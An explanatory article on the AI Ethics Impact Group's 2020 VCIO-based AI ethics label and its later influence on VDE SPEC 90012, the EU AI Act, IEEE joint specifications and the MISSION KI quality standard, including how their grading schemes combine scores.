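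Very little is known about how the group reached its decisions. No published source records how often the members met, who attended or which alternatives they discussed. On its website, the group presents the findings and looks forward to a broad debate afterwards. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Ethics of Algorithms* page has five videos in which members explain the framework, but nothing about how they developed it. Besides its 17 authors, the 2020 report credits only its editor, Nora Manthey, with work on the text. Her task was to make it accessible to readers.

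There is some evidence of outside comment on the design. The AI Ethics Impact Group reports that standards committees had discussed elements of the label and the classification, and that some had received them "broadly favourably". It does not say which committees or what objections they raised. Hallensleben was convenor of two of the bodies the group lists as active in the field, the European focus group on AI and the IEC's SEG 10. The group was also in contact with European Commission officials before publication, but neither this nor the committee discussions amounted to public participation.

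The group may have had the public consultation on the Algo.Rules in mind. But its participants commented on general rules, not on a grading scale, a choice of six values or a method for combining indicators.

The published sources record no disagreement among the 17 authors. Complete agreement would be surprising in a group of philosophers, engineers and policy specialists, especially on questions such as whether good results can offset bad ones. The inconsistency over compensation might reflect different views within the group, but it could equally be an oversight.

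DIN and DKE's project on ethics in autonomous machines and vehicles, which ran over much of the same period, is more fully documented. The project team held a kick-off event in April 2019 and reviewed ethics guidelines published up to July of that year. At a workshop that month, experts discussed whether the requirements were technically feasible. The team then put its drafts on an online platform where anyone could register and comment. At a final workshop in January 2020, experts discussed all the comments, and the team revised parts of the text. The 77 experts came from eight interest groups.

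DIN and DKE also list the guidelines they examined and explain how they reduced the requirements to ten attributes. Their list differs considerably from the label, as it includes human autonomy but has no separate attribute for justice or environmental sustainability. A reader can trace these differences to the project's stated method and its focus on machines and vehicles, but would find it much harder to see how the AI Ethics Impact Group chose its values.

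The comparison is somewhat unfair to the group, because DIN and DKE had about 18 months and public funding, while the group had about six months and described its publication as a working paper. Experts can reasonably publish a proposal first and consult people later, but consultation is part of the group's method, which holds that people must negotiate criteria, indicators and observables. The group left most of that negotiation to European standards committees, which it asked to complete the tables and reconsider which values to include and what to call them.

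## How the report was published and what came of it

### Publication during the White Paper consultation

The report came out on 2 April 2020 as a free 56-page PDF. The AI Standards Hub, a British online library of AI standards, lists it under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 licence. Anyone may copy and adapt the material, even commercially, if they credit the source and release any adapted version under the same licence.

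In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, an early outline of a future law, and collected comments on it until June. Hallensleben told HLRS that the group had timed the end of its work to coincide with this consultation. He said it had also been talking with "the key AI people" at the Commission for several months so that the new rules could benefit from the group's approach. No published source records what they discussed.

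### Two requests and the AI Act

The White Paper split AI applications into two groups. High-risk applications would have to meet binding requirements, while providers of all others could apply for a voluntary quality label. The AI Ethics Impact Group asked for four or five risk classes instead of two, and for a graded label instead of a simple seal.

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to a German government bill published by the Bundestag, the act applies in principle from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025) is a proposal to amend the act and simplify its implementation.

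The EU's AI Act did not adopt the graded label the group had proposed. The act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's usual system for product rules (Weindauer and von Janowski, *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, 2024). Under that system, manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets the legal requirements. The mark has no levels, so it is closer to the seal the group wanted to avoid.

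The act comes closer to meeting the second request. Weindauer and von Janowski count four risk classes, plus separate rules for general-purpose AI. The act bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and imposes transparency duties on certain others. Most remaining systems face few obligations. The group's matrix also ranges from no rating at the lowest level to a ban at the highest.

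However, the two schemes classify systems differently. The act relies largely on lists of products and purposes, whereas the group's assessors would judge potential harm and dependence case by case. The 2024 text lists the targeting of job adverts as a high-risk use, but the group put job adverts in the middle of its scale. The act exempts military systems, so it does not cover autonomous weapons, which the group gave as an example of a use to prohibit.

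No available source shows that the group influenced the act's risk classes. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a government advisory body, had already proposed five levels in October 2019, before the group published. *AI Trust Standard & Label*, an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI tools, comes closest to claiming influence. It describes the group's later specification as "one of the inputs" into the technical standards that support the act, but does not identify any standard that uses it. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue.

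### VDE SPEC 90012

On 25 April 2022, VDE published VDE SPEC 90012, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Peylo, Slama and colleagues, 2022), which develops the VCIO model further. The specification completed much of what the group had left open. It added tables for privacy and reliability and assigned letters to the graded answers.

Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated the specification, and Hallensleben led the project. The document names 22 people. Ten worked for Bosch, BASF, Siemens or SAP, and one for the inspection company TÜV Süd. The list includes no consumer organisation or trade union. No AI company had taken part in 2020. Companies could now tell the project which evidence developers were able to supply, but they were also helping to write a scale for grading products like their own.

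Seven of the 2020 report's 17 authors took part: Hallensleben, Hauschke, Grünke, Hagendorff, Hubig, Loh and Puntschuh. Nobody from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, HLRS or the Kaiserslautern lab took part. The foundation had brought the experience of public consultation to the original group, and no published source explains its absence.

Peylo and colleagues state in their preface that a consortium can develop a VDE SPEC without involving all potential stakeholders, and that VDE published no draft of this one for comment. The specification is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than a full standard would be.

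It replaced justice with fairness and reduced the six values to five: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Environmental sustainability no longer had its own grade and became one of three criteria under fairness, alongside fairness during development and working conditions in the supply chain. Human oversight, which had no grade in 2020, became a criterion under accountability.

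Peylo and colleagues also changed the group's vocabulary. The group had called a value a general ethical concern, but they write "a general trustworthiness concern" while presenting the passage as a quotation. The planned label became an AI Trust Label. Trustworthiness was the Commission's preferred term and may have suited companies better, though the specification gives no reason for the change.

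The specification dropped the risk classes. It describes a product independently of the risk it poses and sets no minimum grades, although companies, users and governments may set their own. In 2020 the risk matrix had provided a basis for judging which grades were good enough for a particular use. The specification gives a hospital no guidance on whether a C for reliability is good enough for diagnosing patients.

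### How the specification combines grades

Where the group had recommended minimum requirements, Peylo and colleagues chose averages with some exceptions. Each letter has a penalty score, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, and the effect of a grade depends on the kind of indicator:

- **Score indicators** simply count towards the average.
- **Negative anchor indicators** are necessary conditions. A G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G, whatever the other results. From F upwards, it counts as an ordinary score.
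- **Positive anchor indicators** are sufficient conditions. An A on one of them gives the whole criterion an A. Any lower grade counts as an ordinary score.
- **Skippable indicators** drop out of the calculation when they do not apply. For example, an assessor can skip privacy indicators if a system collects no personal data.

Assessors check the negative anchors first, then the positive ones, and only then calculate an average. A criterion with a G on a negative anchor and an A on a positive one therefore gets a G. Assessors then average the criteria, with equal weights and no anchors, to grade the value.

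The specification's example has two indicators, one with an A and one with a B. Their scores, 0 and 1, average 0.5, which rounds up to 1, so the result is a B.

The instruction to round "to the next integer" could mean rounding to the nearest whole number or rounding up. The example does not show which is meant, because 0.5 becomes 1 either way. Three As and a B average 0.25, which becomes an A when rounded to the nearest whole number but a B when rounded up. The phrase "rounded average" elsewhere in the chapter suggests rounding to the nearest whole number, so the calculations below do that.

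Averaging can hide serious failures. Suppose a product gets a G for fairness during development but an A for both working conditions and ecology. These grades score 6, 0 and 0, which average to 2, so the product receives a C for fairness. A buyer worried about discrimination would learn little from that C. The negative anchors do not prevent this, because they work only within a criterion.

The scoring rules are also lenient within a criterion. If a necessary condition receives an F and three other indicators receive an A, the average is 1.25 and the criterion gets a B. The group's minimum-requirements rule could have prevented this. But averaging gives companies a reason to keep improving individual indicators, and the group had admitted that its own rule might not.

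The specification is stricter about systems with several parts. If a product uses two data sets and only one is well documented, the worse result counts. Suppliers can also have a component assessed separately, so a manufacturer who builds it into a larger product does not have to repeat the check.

### The AI Trust Label

VDE wanted the specification to lead to a label on products. According to the OECD catalogue, companies could use the scheme to grade themselves or have an outside body certify the result. This is looser than the group's 2020 suggestion that independent assessors confirm grades from A to D.

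In October 2022 VDE agreed to work with Confiance.ai, a French industrial and research consortium, on a Franco-German label that they aimed to create by 2023. Hallensleben told VDE that only products carrying the label would ultimately succeed in the market, even worldwide. In Euro Security's *Confiance.ai and VDE join forces to create the future franco-german label*, he said that agreeing on principles was "quite straightforward" and that the big challenge was putting them into practice.

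The partners missed their target date, but in November 2024 they produced another specification with the engineering association IEEE and the French organisation Positive AI. The IEEE Standards Association announced this Joint Specification V1.0 as a combination of VDE SPEC 90012, IEEE's own certification programme and Positive AI's framework. It has a graded scale and six principles. One of the principles is social and environmental well-being, which gave the environment back some of the prominence it had lost in 2022.

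The announcement still called the label "upcoming" and invited companies and policymakers to help develop it. The partners passed the specification to an IEEE working group, P8000, to turn it into a standard. IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, but they belong to IEEE's existing certification programme, so the figure is not evidence that anyone uses the VDE scheme.

More than six years after the group proposed the AI Trust Label, searches found no product carrying it, no public evidence of its use in a tender, and no page about the AI Trust Alliance planned alongside it. In July 2026 VDE was still presenting the specification as one of four building blocks for showing that AI is trustworthy. The label may still appear through IEEE.

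### MISSION KI

The VCIO model has made more progress in MISSION KI, a German government programme. The National Academy of Science and Engineering (acatech) ran the programme from May 2023 to December 2025 with funding from the federal digital ministry.

On 26 November 2025 the partners presented a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) names the other developers as PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute. They wrote the standard mainly for start-ups and smaller companies, which can use it to document the quality of their systems for customers, investors and public buyers.

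The OECD's *MISSION KI* entry describes a test catalogue built on the group's VCIO approach and lists VDE SPEC 90012 as one of the catalogue's three main sources. The other two are a Fraunhofer catalogue for testing AI and the German information security office's criteria for AI cloud services. According to IEEE, the programme also used the joint specification.

The assessment begins with a description of the system and its purpose. The company then decides whether each requirement needs high, moderate or low protection. In software that distributes electricity, for instance, non-discrimination matters little because the decisions depend on technical data, but operators and regulators must be able to understand those decisions. Reliability is important in every system. Next, the company grades the system from A to D and compares the results with the grade required for each level of protection,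 which is an A when the need is high.

This restores the link between grades and context that the 2022 specification had dropped, although it does so without the group's risk matrix. The main differences between the three frameworks are as follows:

| | 2020 report | VDE SPEC 90012 | MISSION KI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main headings | Six values | Five values | Six quality dimensions |
| Scale | A to G | A to G | A to D |
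| Environment | Separate grade | Criterion under fairness | No separate heading |
| Human oversight | No grade | Criterion under accountability | Separate heading |
| Risk | Five classes | No classes | Three levels of protection need |
| Overall result | Grade for each value | Grade for each value | Pass or fail |

The last row differs considerably from the group's proposal. According to acatech, the programme set out to define a voluntary AI quality label. Its standard produces a report with detailed results, but the overall outcome is a pass or a fail. The IEEE Standards Association had promoted the joint specification because it was more nuanced than pass-or-fail tests. A pass is easier for a small company to advertise and for a public buyer to demand, but it cannot show which of two products that pass is better.

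A company can carry out the whole assessment itself, and outside validation is optional. The standard calls for documents and technical tests, which reduces the risk of empty claims. A result applies only to the version assessed and lapses if the system or its purpose changes significantly. Even so, the group's objection to internal ethics boards could also be raised against a self-declared pass, since outsiders may never see how the company reached its conclusion.

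Figures are missing on how widely the MISSION KI standard and the AI Trust Standard & Label are used. The OECD catalogue lists no use cases for the MISSION KI standard or, in an April 2026 entry, for the AI Trust Standard & Label. Companies need not report to the OECD, however, so both may still be in use. The MISSION KI programme released its digital assessment tool as open-source software, and VDE has offered paid help with assessments since February 2026. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes workshops and a final report but gives no customer numbers.

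Germany's TÜV inspection organisations have developed their own AI certification programme. According to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, it will enter regular operation in 2027, after a trial with a software company, the Baden-Württemberg police and a care advice system. In the association's survey, 73 per cent of respondents considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important, though the figure calls for some caution because the TÜV organisations sell such certificates. No available source links their programme to the VCIO model.

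### A revision by one of the authors

The most detailed published criticism of the model comes from Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Hillerbrand also co-wrote the 2020 report. The three consider the VCIO model a workable way to compare and measure ethical aspects of AI. Their main criticism is that the report, *From Principles to Practice*, never states its principles.

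They define a value as something good or desirable, such as well-being, and a principle as something that tells people how to act. They add a level of principles between values and criteria, calling the result the VPCIO model, because a developer who knows only that well-being matters does not yet know what to do. They also argue that most AI ethics guidelines already contain principles, many of them widely shared.

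Their version has three values: well-being, justice and understanding. Transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability become principles. Under well-being, for example, one principle is to enhance autonomy, and a criterion for it is that the system improves human decision-making. One indicator is whether the system encourages users to make decisions. To earn an A, a robot would have to give its operator all the relevant information and make it as easy to reject its suggestions as to accept them.

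The extra level makes the reasoning easier to follow, but it does not remove the difficulty Hubig identified. Someone still has to decide which principles follow from a value and which criteria follow from a principle, so the new model adds one more step at which people can disagree.

Martin and colleagues also question how the 2022 specification treats necessary conditions. They apply their model to a robot from a publicly funded research project, which searches for radiological hazards, and to software that swaps faces in pictures. Because the scenarios are fictional, they test the model's logic rather than its performance in use.

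In one scenario, the robot's measures against attacks are only partly defined, so it receives a D on that indicator. Under the specification, only a G would fail the criterion. The authors argue that a D is already unacceptable when lives may depend on the robot, so they give the whole criterion a D. The grade for well-being is still a B if assessors then average as usual, but it is a D if they carry the failure up through every level.

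In another scenario, the robot detects people of colour 50 per cent of the time and other people 95 per cent of the time. The authors think this failure should determine the grade for justice as a whole, because someone the robot misses could die. They accept that assessors might average a low rating for non-discrimination with other ratings if the face-swapping software works less well when one person is white and the other is not, as long as the low rating remains visible.

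They conclude that assessors should adapt the thresholds and the rules for combining grades to each use. That makes a rating more meaningful to the people affected but weakens the comparison between products that the label was supposed to allow. If a D means failure for one system but not another, a buyer cannot compare their grades without knowing which rules applied. The 2020 report had tried to avoid this problem by separating the description of a system from the judgement about its use.

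Searches turn up little independent criticism of the label itself and no reply from the group to this revision. The later frameworks contain more practical disagreement than the academic literature does. VDE SPEC 90012 uses different values and combines grades differently, and the MISSION KI standard also has a shorter scale.

### The group since 2020

When the AI Ethics Impact Group published the report, it said it looked forward to refining its criteria with other stakeholders. Some members did so through VDE SPEC 90012, but as part of a new consortium. The group's website still presented the 2020 findings in May 2024. Searches found no later meeting or publication in the group's name, and no announcement that it had disbanded. It most likely stopped working as a group soon after the report appeared.
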